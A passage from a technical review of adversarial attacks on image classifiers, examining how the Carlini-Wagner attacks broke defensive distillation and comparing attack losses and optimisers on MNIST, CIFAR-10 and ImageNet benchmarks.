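The sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the pixel does. The repaired attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. A pair's effect on the target is the sum of its two pixels' separate effects, so the best pair consists of the two best pixels. This explains why Carlini and Wagner lost no accuracy by searching for single pixels instead of pairs, which by their count reduced the computation by a factor of 768. The zero sum also means that the old and new scores rank pixels in the same order whenever α is positive. Carlini and Wagner report slightly better results with the new score, and the gain presumably came from rounding or from dropping the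 conditions on the signs of α and β.

On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time, compared with the 0.45% that Papernot and colleagues had reported for the original. It changed an average of 36.4 of the image's 784 pixels, or 4.6%. (The reported figure of 4.7% assumes 768 pixels.) The attack also worked at the other temperatures tested between 1 and 100.

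The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network, with 45 changed pixels on average. By these figures, distillation had made the network easier to fool. Carlini and Wagner call this "not an entirely fair comparison" because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. They don't say whether they also divided the ordinary network's logits by 100. Doing so would have made its probabilities nearly uniform and restored the equal weighting of classes.

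It seems fairer to test each network with the version of JSMA that suits it. The original attack succeeded 95.89% of the time on the undefended MNIST network of Papernot and colleagues, and the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on the distilled network. The small difference is not meaningful because the networks came from different groups, but these results show no sign that distillation protected the network.

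### The three new attacks

Unlike the July attack, the August attacks did not require knowing what the defence did to the logits, and Carlini and Wagner ran the same attacks on ordinary and distilled networks. If a defender multiplies every logit by 100, the margin loss and its gradient also grow by a factor of 100. The search over c can then find a value 100 times smaller, so the attack minimises the same expression as before.

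Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence at T = 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Papernot and colleagues' network design. All the earlier attacks failed on these networks, but the new L0, L2 and L∞ attacks succeeded every time, even against the hardest target class. The table gives the average distortion for random targets.

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
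| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

The L0 results compare most directly with the original claims, because JSMA also measures distortion by the number of pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation made MNIST networks about nine times as robust and CIFAR-10 networks between six and seven times. Under the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, the gains fall to 19% on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. On the distilled MNIST network, even the hardest targets required changing an average of 36 pixels, compared with the limit of 112 at which JSMA had stopped.

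Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value", with the L0 and L2 attacks doing slightly worse than before and the L∞ attack about the same. This describes the MNIST results reasonably well but fits the CIFAR-10 results poorly, since the L2 and L∞ distortions there rose by about 80%. For the hardest targets, the L∞ distortion doubled, from 0.019 to 0.038.

Whether an 80% increase has any value depends on what the defence is for. An attacker can still always find a change too small for anyone to notice. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distortion of 0.60 changes each value by about three grey levels out of 255, compared with one and a half for the ordinary network. But the distance to the nearest known adversarial example is clearly larger for the distilled network, at 0.60 compared with 0.33, and the phrase "almost no value" obscures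 that difference.

The increase may not reflect real robustness. Both figures are upper bounds, and the search may have been less effective on the distilled network. A badly chosen c could cause this in the L2 attack, since the right value is much smaller for the distilled network. However, the L∞ attack depends much less on c, and its distortion rose by nearly the same factor. Soft labels may have helped a little on this dataset, where the ordinary network overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on others. The published figures also seem to come from one trained network of each kind, so they don't show how much the distortion varies between training runs.

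One entry in the published results suggests instead that distillation made the network easier to attack. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the average L∞ distortion is 0.002 on the distilled network and 0.0092 on the ordinary one. The 0.002 figure is almost certainly a misprint, because a valid altered image must differ from the original by at least one grey level, or 0.0039. About a fifth of the test images need no change because the network already misclassifies them, but they are too few to bring the average down to 0.002.

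### The effect of temperature

The strongest evidence for the defence had been the steady fall in JSMA's success as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner repeated this experiment on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacking each with both JSMA and their own L2 attack. JSMA's success again fell rapidly. For the L2 attack with random targets, the correlation between temperature and average distortion was −0.05.

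In other words, a higher temperature disabled JSMA without moving the adversarial examples away. This is what the account of oversized logits predicts.

The experiment compares distilled networks only with each other, since even the network at T = 1 was trained on soft labels. It therefore can't explain why attacks on distilled MNIST networks needed somewhat more distortion than attacks on ordinary ones, but it suggests that the temperature was not the reason. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10, where the difference was larger and the result would have been more informative.

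### The second break, by transfer

The August paper also breaks the defence without computing gradients on the distilled network, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and then feeding them to the distilled one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had used a similar attack, with a substitute network trained on the distilled network's outputs. Carlini and Wagner instead used the confidence parameter κ, which sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the highest other logit.

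Two networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, but their decision boundaries differ. Suppose that moving an input in the attack's direction changes the label on the attacker's own network at a distance of 1.8 and on the other network at 2.3. An attack with κ = 0 stops at 1.8 and fools only the attacker's network. If the target label's lead on that network grows by 10 for each further unit of distance, an attack with κ = 6 continues to 2.4 and fools both.

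Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose roughly linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, the examples still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

The transfer attack works even where gradients are blocked because the attacker computes every gradient on the ordinary network and uses the distilled network only to label the finished image. The distilled network's very large logits don't matter either, since κ refers to the ordinary network's logits. Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence must break transfer, because otherwise an attacker can always attack an easier network and transfer the results.

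The transfer test provides less information about how close the adversarial examples are to the originals. Carlini and Wagner give success rates for the transferred images but no distortions, and a high κ requires more distortion. On an ordinary MNIST network, they had found that the absolute values of the logits added up to only 5.8 on average. If the source network in the transfer test was at all similar, a logit lead of 40 is far larger than a clean image would produce, and the images may have changed quite visibly.

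It is also unclear why the distilled network needed twice the κ. Its decision boundaries may have been somewhat farther away, which would fit the modest rise in L2 distortion on MNIST. Training on soft labels may also have made the second network less like the first, so that adversarial images transferred less reliably even at the same distance.

### Was the new loss needed?

The margin loss was sufficient to break defensive distillation, but the evidence suggests that it was not necessary. Carlini and Wagner say that L-BFGS, the oldest of the attacks, works on a distilled network if the attacker either replaces cross-entropy with the margin loss or keeps cross-entropy and divides the logits by T. They give no distortions for either change. The July version of JSMA also broke distillation by dividing the logits by T.

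Katzir and Elovici go further and argue that some simple attacks needed no repair. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two randomly chosen MNIST digits, both normally and with distillation at T = 30. With two classes, each image has two logits, so they could plot it as a point. They compared plots of one digit's test images before and after each attack. If a point crosses the diagonal, where the two logits are equal, the image now fools the network.

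On the ordinary network, all six attacks they tried sent most of the points across. On the distilled network, the results split:

| Attack | Aim | Result on the distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | untargeted | mostly blocked |
| Iterated gradient sign | untargeted | mostly blocked |
| JSMA | targeted | mostly blocked |
| Fast gradient sign | targeted | succeeds |
| Iterated gradient sign | targeted | succeeds |
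| Carlini-Wagner | targeted | succeeds |

The targeted gradient-sign attacks are older and far simpler than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Katzir and Elovici conclude that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds because it has a target, not because it is sophisticated. They say JSMA fails because half of its calculation concerns the true class, whose gradient has vanished.

Their charts show the contrast clearly, but they report no success rates or distortions. The experiment can therefore show that a simple attack succeeds, but not whether it succeeds as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack or with as small a change. Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier found the targeted form effective at T = 50, and their evidence is broader because it covers ten-class networks on three datasets.

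Ross and Doshi-Velez also got JSMA to work on a distilled MNIST network, which neither Papernot and colleagues nor Katzir and Elovici had managed. They used a public implementation and allowed it to change up to 25% of the pixels instead of 14%. Eleven volunteers looked at a selection of the resulting images and never judged the target digit to be the most plausible reading, so the extra changes had not turned one digit into another. Ross and Doshi-Velez selected images on which the attack had succeeded, so the experiment does not give a success rate, but it suggests that JSMA's failure was less complete than the original figures implied.

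The target may not be the deciding factor, however, since all the untargeted attacks in these experiments used the true class's cross-entropy. Katzir and Elovici also state that the Carlini-Wagner attack has no untargeted form, but Carlini's released code contains one.

A later retest changed only the attack's loss. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which Carlini co-authored, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues studied attacks that fail for technical reasons. They distilled an MNIST network and attacked 100 test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. The table shows the share of images that the network still classified correctly.

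| Attack | Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | computed from the softmax | 95% |
| Projected gradient descent, repaired | computed from the logits | 1% |
| APGD | cross-entropy | 99% |
| APGD | rescaled margin between logits | 0% |

APGD is normally stronger than plain projected gradient descent, but with cross-entropy it did no better. Computing the loss from the logits lowered accuracy by a further 94 points for one optimiser and 99 for the other. These runs appear to be untargeted, since a targeted cross-entropy loss would normally keep its gradient. If so, an untargeted attack easily defeats the defence once it uses the logits, and choosing a target class is only one of several ways to avoid the lost gradient.

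Pintor and colleagues also ran both of the failing attacks on ten images with no limit on the size of the change, and both still failed on all ten. With no limit, an attack can turn the image into a picture of any other digit, so adversarial examples certainly exist. Failing to find one means the attack is faulty and is not evidence that the network is robust. If Papernot and colleagues had run this check in 2015, they would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

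An attacker in 2016 could therefore have broken the defence in at least three ways: by dividing the logits, by choosing a target for the gradient-sign attack, or by using any sensible loss on the logits, not only the hard margin. The August attacks added a search for small changes that works on both distilled and ordinary networks without adjustment, so the distances for the two can be compared directly. The attack in the July note did worse on the ordinary network than on the distilled one, which made its two results hard to compare.

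### The unexplained case of fast gradient sign

Carlini and Wagner report that the fast gradient sign attack still fails on a distilled network even after the attacker divides the logits by T. They could not explain this exception.

The evidence for the exception is thin. Carlini and Wagner cite the 2016 report in which Papernot and McDaniel tested fast gradient sign on MNIST. That report gives success rates at different temperatures, but it doesn't describe an attacker who divides the logits. Vanished gradients are enough to explain its low success rate at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner may have run the test themselves, but they give no figures.

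Later work has not resolved the question. Neither Ross and Doshi-Velez nor Katzir and Elovici tried dividing the logits when they tested the fast gradient sign attack.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that distilled networks resisted fast-gradient-sign images made using other networks no better than undefended networks did, and often worse. A single step of this kind can therefore reach an adversarial example, so if the exception is real, the distilled network's own gradient must point in a poor direction even after the division.

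A simpler reason may be that Carlini and Wagner define fast gradient sign as a targeted attack, and a single targeted step is weak against any network. On their ordinary MNIST network, it reached a random target only 42% of the time and never reached the hardest target, even with a free choice of ε, so a low success rate on the distilled network would be less surprising. This doesn't settle the matter, because the two networks can't be compared without the figures. A simple experiment could settle it by running both forms of the attack on the same distilled network, with and without the division, and reporting all four success rates.

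### The extended version of the defence

In 2017 Papernot and McDaniel accepted that transfer attacks and optimisation attacks both worked, and proposed a new version of the defence to withstand them. It keeps the two rounds of training but drops the high temperature. Instead, the second network learns to assign suspect inputs to an extra output called the outlier class.

The training labels for this class come from the first network's uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel measured it with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Normally dropout is active only during training. Here they left it on, passed each training image through the first network N times, and measured how much the logits varied:

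σ(x) = (1/N)·Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

In this formula, zⱼᵐ is the logit of class j on pass m, and z̄ⱼ is its average over all the passes. The second network's label for the image then gives a·σ(x)/σₘₐₓ to the outlier class and the rest to the correct class, where a is a weight and σₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty in the training set.

Papernot and McDaniel used a = 0.9 and N = 20. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for the outlier class, so the second network learns to reject it even though it is legitimate. Raising a catches more adversarial examples but also rejects more real images, and they found that accuracy fell too much when a was 1 or higher. Using more than about 20 passes brought no further benefit.

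They also added a penalty to the training loss, aimed at the very small changes that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds. It is a margin loss, borrowed from the attack and turned to the defender's use:

−γ·max(max over wrong classes of zⱼ − z of the correct class, κ)

The signs in this formula look wrong. With the published setting of κ = 40, the term is constant unless a wrong class leads by more than 40, in which case training would reward the lead. Papernot and McDaniel probably meant γ·max(…, −κ), which encourages the network to keep the correct class up to 40 ahead of the wrong ones. A lead that large could bring back some of the vanishing-gradient problem, because 32-bit code starts rounding parts of the cross-entropy gradient to zero at much smaller leads. The penalty had a very small weight, γ = 0.0005, so the network may never have reached such a large lead.

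Papernot and McDaniel tested the extended defence on MNIST with a small convolutional network. The defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of them as outliers. They counted an attack as defeated if the network gave the original label or chose the outlier class. Against the undefended network, the fast gradient, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner attacks had succeeded 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively.

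The defended network correctly handled a large share of the fast-gradient and JSMA images when the L2 distortion was below 4. Protection weakened as the distortion grew, though above about 5 the attacks were starting to alter the digit itself. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged an "evasion window" against the Carlini-Wagner attack for κ between 2 and 2.5.

Such a window is enough for a white-box attacker, who can try several values of κ and keep whichever image works. It is also odd that the attack should succeed only inside a window. By definition, a successful targeted attack gives the target class the largest logit, ahead of even the outlier class, so the network neither recovers the correct label nor detects the attack. The many failures outside the window suggest that the search often failed to find such an image, or that its loss left out the outlier's logit. In either case, a more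 careful attack might have widened the window considerably. Papernot and McDaniel also ran the slower attacks on fewer images, and they call their evaluation preliminary.

To check for gradient masking, they made adversarial examples on two other networks, one undefended and one with the same defence, and transferred them to the defended network. The transferred examples succeeded about as often as direct attacks. Against the original defence, transferred examples had worked far better than direct fast gradient sign attacks, so the similar rates are reasonable evidence that the masking had largely gone. They don't show that the network was robust, because a weak attack would do badly both directly and by transfer.

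Nobody seems to have independently tested the extended version. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method and repeats its inventors' conclusions, including that the network flags transferred examples as outliers more readily than direct ones. Pintor and colleagues retested only the original defence, but they also attacked Deep Neural Rejection, another defence that adds a rejection class. Its accuracy under the original attack was 75%, partly because the search kept getting stuck in the rejection class. When they ran more iterations and changed the loss to steer away from that class, accuracy fell to 3%. The two defences work differently, so the extended distillation might do better, but nobody appears to have tried the same change of loss on it.

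## How the attacks compare with gradient-sign attacks

All the older attacks failed when Carlini and Wagner ran them on distilled networks, so that experiment can't show how much stronger the new attacks are in general. For a fairer test, they ran both sets of attacks on undefended networks, using the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly.

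### The 2016 results

Gradient-sign attacks limit distortion to a fixed ε. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest ε at which each attack reached its target, and recorded a failure only if no ε worked. The iterated version took steps of 1/256, about one grey level. The table gives the average L∞ distortion of the successful attempts, with success rates in brackets.

| Dataset and target | Fast gradient sign | Iterated gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner L∞ |
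|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.22 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.13 (100%) |
| MNIST, random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| MNIST, hardest | none (0%) | 0.26 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| ImageNet, easiest | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
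| ImageNet, random | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The fast gradient sign attack takes a single step, which often fails to reach a chosen class. With random targets it succeeded 42% of the time on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. A larger ε could not help, because the direction of the step depends only on the original image. In its usual untargeted form, where any wrong class counts, the attack almost always succeeded, though on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it needed about two thirds more distortion than the Carlini-Wagner attack.

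Taking many small steps removes most of the difference. With random targets, the iterated attack always succeeded on MNIST and needed 19% more distortion than the new attack. On CIFAR-10 it needed about 8% more. The new attack's advantage was clearest on ImageNet, where the iterated attack needed three times the distortion for the hardest targets.

The iterated attack did better than the new attack in one case, the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, where its average distortion was 0.0078 against 0.0092. Carlini and Wagner don't discuss this exception, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. Their L∞ attack lowers its threshold τ by 10% at a time, so it can overshoot the smallest reachable distortion by up to 11%, which is too little to fully explain the 18% gap. On ImageNet, all three attacks tied at a distortion of 0.004. This is one grey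 level, the smallest possible difference between two valid images, so no attack could have done better.

Carlini and Wagner also write that on ImageNet they can produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This must have worked for only some images and targets, because flipping the lowest bit changes a value by one grey level, or 0.0039, while random targets needed a change of 0.006 on average and the hardest needed 0.01.

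The gains were larger in the other two distances, L2 and L0. DeepFool, the strongest earlier L2 attack, needed an average distortion of 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, while the new L2 attack needed 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for its easiest targets. In L0, with random targets on MNIST, the new attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56.

JSMA could not run on ImageNet because searching every pair of pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations per step. Carlini and Wagner counted this as a 100% failure rate. Their repaired version of JSMA, from a month earlier, avoided this search by choosing single pixels, but they give no ImageNet result for it.

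Carlini and Wagner started all three attacks from a completely black image and targeted each digit in turn. In an earlier experiment of this kind with JSMA, people could recognise the target digit in the images for 0, 2, 3 and 5. With the new attacks, they could not recognise any of the digits. JSMA, a weaker attack, had produced images that resembled the digits because it changed far more pixels than it needed to fool the network.

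Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and 10 times slower than iterated gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, after they had sped up the public JSMA code by a factor of 50. They chose not to publish exact times because they had written some of the attacks to run hundreds of images in parallel and others not. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for someone who wants to fool a classifier once. Speed matters much more in adversarial training, where the defender has to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

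### Why distances and success rates don't compare

Most evaluations run a gradient-sign attack at one fixed ε and report how often it succeeds, but Carlini and Wagner searched over ε. A minimum-distortion attack gives a distance for each image. These distances provide more information than a success rate at a single ε, because the success rate at any budget ε is the fraction of images with a distance of at most ε.

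An attack with a lower average distance can also succeed on fewer images at a given budget. Suppose attack A needs distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on four images, and attack B needs 0.25 on each. B has the lower average, 0.25 against 0.3, but at a budget of 0.2, A succeeds on three images and B on none. At a budget of 0.3, B succeeds on all four and A still on only three. Which attack is stronger depends on the budget, and neither the average nor the success rate at a single budget shows this.

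The two kinds of attack also stop in different places. A minimum-distortion attack with κ = 0 ends just past the decision boundary. A fixed-budget attack does not minimize distortion, so it may use the rest of its budget to raise the loss after the label has changed. Its images then have roughly as much distortion as the evaluator allowed, usually with a more confident wrong label. A visual comparison of the two sets of images therefore mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of ε.

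A fair comparison between fixed-budget attacks and attacks that minimize the perturbation has to convert one kind of result into the other. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack repeatedly to search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. For L∞, they start at one grey level, double the budget after each failure, and bisect once they have both a success and a failure. If an attack fails at budgets of one and two levels and succeeds at four, the next run tries three. They allow ten runs within the attack's total computation limit, so each run gets only about a tenth of it.

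The choice of ε also affects comparisons between defended networks. Scionis and colleagues ranked networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at various values of ε. Moving away from the customary ε shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks by at least two places under L∞. They recommend plotting accuracy against ε over the whole range. A minimum-distortion attack makes this easy because one run gives the entire curve.

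### Separating the loss from the optimiser

The Carlini-Wagner attack differs from fast gradient sign in its loss, number of steps, optimiser and way of limiting distortion, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of the margin loss alone. The iterated gradient-sign attack uses the same cross-entropy loss as the single-step version, so the rise in success from 42% to 100% on MNIST, and from 2% to 99% on ImageNet, came from taking more steps. Only the remaining difference in distortion between the iterated attack and Carlini-Wagner, such as 0.19 against 0.16 on MNIST, could be due to the margin loss, and that difference also includes the effects of Adam and the shrinking threshold.

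A cleaner test changes only the loss in an iterated gradient-sign attack, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested both losses on networks they had trained on adversarial examples in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which made projected gradient descent the usual fixed-budget attack. Yu and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the MNIST network from that work, with 100 steps and a budget of 0.3. Cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 93.06% and the margin loss to 93.19%, so the margin loss was very slightly weaker on this network.

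The largest comparison is in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, by Croce and Hein. They attacked 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, using three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss and a rescaled margin called DLR. For each loss, they tried projected gradient descent with and without momentum at three step sizes, and their own optimiser, APGD. The table shows the networks' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The first row is for the best of the six standard settings, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

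| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

With a fixed step of any size, the loss tends to level off early, so further iterations achieve little. APGD instead begins with a very large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, APGD halves the step and returns to the best image so far.

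On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of optimiser. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the average accuracy by about 4.4 points with either optimiser, while replacing the standard optimiser with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. APGD beat all six settings of the standard optimiser on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

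An average of this kind can depend heavily on a few networks. Yu and colleagues published results for each network they tested, including 15 trained on CIFAR-10 to resist L∞ attacks. Across those 15, the margin loss reduced accuracy by an average of 3.7 points more than cross-entropy, close to the gap Croce and Hein found. But one network accounts for most of that difference. Its defence, which controls what its designers call neural level sets, leaves almost no usable cross-entropy gradient. Cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.12%, while the margin loss reduced it to 40.07%. Without that network, the average gap is 1.1 points, and cross-entropy was the stronger loss on three of the other 14. Cross-entropy was also stronger on all five MNIST networks, by 0.09 to 0.24 points.

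For L2, choosing the margin loss over cross-entropy makes little difference. Croce and Hein call the differences marginal, and on the five L2 networks that Yu and colleagues tested, the results for the two losses were always within 0.9 points of each other. The margin loss seems to give a modest advantage on most large networks, none on some, and a very large one where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished, as it had with defensive distillation.

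### The scale of the logits and the DLR loss

A weakness of the margin loss is that its size depends on the scale of the logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack compensates by searching over c, and gradient-sign attacks are unaffected because they use only the sign of the gradient. Rescaling the logits does affect attacks that fix c or take steps in proportion to the gradient. If a defender multiplied every logit by 100, a step proportional to the gradient would grow from 0.01 to 1.

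Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask the margin's gradient, just as oversized logits mask the gradient of cross-entropy. Large logits do not flatten the margin, so a defender would have to shrink them until the effect of each pixel was too small for 32-bit arithmetic.

DLR, the difference-of-logits ratio, removes the dependence on scale altogether. The aim is a loss that stays the same when a constant is added to every logit or when every logit is multiplied by a positive constant, since neither change affects the label. The margin already meets the first condition, because the added constant cancels in the subtraction. To meet the second, Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between logits, which grows by the same factor. With Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and Z₍₃₎ as the three largest logits in descending order, the loss is:

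DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

The attacker tries to raise it. For three sets of logits, with the first class the true one, the losses are:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Largest wrong logit minus true | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 17, 13, 9 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 1000, 600, 200 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | −400 | −0.5 |

For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it is positive when a wrong class leads. If the logits become 6, 10 and 2, for example, it is 0.5. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, it would be Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₂₎, which equals the margin on a correctly classified image. The ratio would then always be −1, and its gradient would be zero.

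The targeted version, whose numerator is Z_y − Zₜ, needs a further change for the same reason. If the true class has the largest logit and the target has the third-largest, dividing by Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ would again always give −1. Croce and Hein therefore replace Z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, which requires at least four classes. With logits of 10, 6, 2 and −2 and the third class as the target, the loss is −(10 − 2)/(10 − 0) = −0.8, and it can change as the attack proceeds.

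The drawback of DLR's scale invariance is that the attack also tries to lower the third-largest logit. At logits of 10, 6 and 2, the derivatives of DLR are −1/16 for the true class, 1/8 for the second class and −1/16 for the third. The attack therefore puts as much effort into lowering the third logit as the true one, although the third has no bearing on the label. Lowering it from 2 to −6 would raise DLR from −0.5 to −0.25 without reducing the true class's lead. The margin's derivatives at the same point are −1, 1 and 0, so an attack that uses the margin puts no effort into changing the third logit.

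Croce and Hein found that on individual networks the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, so they consider DLR more stable. Yu and colleagues used a different step schedule and found that the margin loss beat DLR on all 30 networks they tested. The difference was often under 0.1 points, but it reached 5 points on the network with neural level sets. DLR is useful in case a network is badly scaled, but on an ordinary network it seems to be very slightly weaker than the plain margin loss.

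### Rounding errors in cross-entropy gradients

Another way to deal with scale is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits before each step. Yu and colleagues worked out which scale does the least damage through rounding. They write Δ for the gap between the two largest logits and multiply all the logits by t/Δ, treating Δ as a constant when they compute the gradient. In an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes then has this coefficient:

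g(t) = (t/Δ) · (1 − p₁)

Here p₁ is the probability of the top class after rescaling. Rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, assumed to be 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the relative error is smallest where g is largest. g is small if t is too small, because of the factor t/Δ, and also if t is too large, because p₁ then approaches 1 and the second factor approaches 0.

For logits of 10, 6 and 2, Δ is 4. Without rescaling, t = 4 and g = 0.018. At t = 1, g is 0.0837, and it peaks at 0.0846 when t is about 1.14, which rescales the logits to 2.86, 1.72 and 0.57. Logits of 1000, 600 and 200 rescale to the same three numbers, so the oversized logits of a distilled network would make no difference to this attack.

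An earlier version of the loss, MIFPE, always used t = 1. The new one, T-MIFPE, finds the best t before every step, with separate formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks and for images that already fool the network. The published formula for the best t contains t on both sides, so the attack has to solve it numerically. In the example above, finding the best t raises g by only 1%.

Yu and colleagues tested the losses with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows the accuracy of five networks under these attacks and, for reference, under AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps. TRADES and MMA are two forms of adversarial training.

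| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 93.06 | 93.19 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 47.69 | 48.66 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

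Leaving aside the network with neural level sets, T-MIFPE reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 L∞ networks by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy and by 0.4 to 2.2 points more than the margin loss. Those are real gains for a change of one line in the loss. The refinement from MIFPE to T-MIFPE added at most 0.2 points on any network, and on both ImageNet networks it made the attack slightly weaker. Yu and colleagues state that both versions always beat cross-entropy, but on the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues their own accuracies show cross-entropy ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 points. (The improvements printed beside those accuracies don't match them.)

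These gains may come mainly from a change in the softmax temperature rather than from reduced rounding error. Multiplying the logits by t/Δ is the same as running the softmax at a temperature of Δ/t. Far from the decision boundary, Δ is large, so the temperature is high and the loss takes several rival classes into account. As the attack approaches the boundary, Δ shrinks, the temperature falls towards zero, and the loss turns into the hard margin. This would help even in exact arithmetic, because the loss is smooth at the start of the search and has its maximum in the right place at the end. On networks with ordinary logits, such as TRADES, the temperature change is a more plausible explanation than rounding errors in the seventh decimal place. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic on the same networks would help settle the question, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing so.

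A better loss cannot find every adversarial example. The MMA network's accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also targets individual wrong classes and includes a gradient-free search, and some combination of these found adversarial examples for another 7% of the images.

### AttackBench and newer results

The attacks compared in the 2016 tables require very different amounts of computation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name the Carlini-Wagner attack among those that benefit when a comparison ignores computation, because it runs an internal search over its own settings. AttackBench corrects for this by limiting every attack to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. If an attack would normally need more, AttackBench stops it at the limit and uses the best adversarial example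 found so far.

AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together. For every image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found. They plot the network's accuracy against ε for these best distances and for the attack under test, and compare the areas under the two curves:

score = (A − area for the attack) / (A − area for the best distances)

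Here A is the network's clean accuracy times the smallest ε at which the best distances bring accuracy to zero. With an A of 1, a best area of 0.3 and an attack area of 0.44, the attack scores (1 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.3), or 80%. An attack that found the smallest known change for every image would score 100%.

The table gives scores for untargeted attacks, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and four defended. AdvLib and ART are public libraries with their own versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. For L2, the gradient attacks step along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

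| Attack | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
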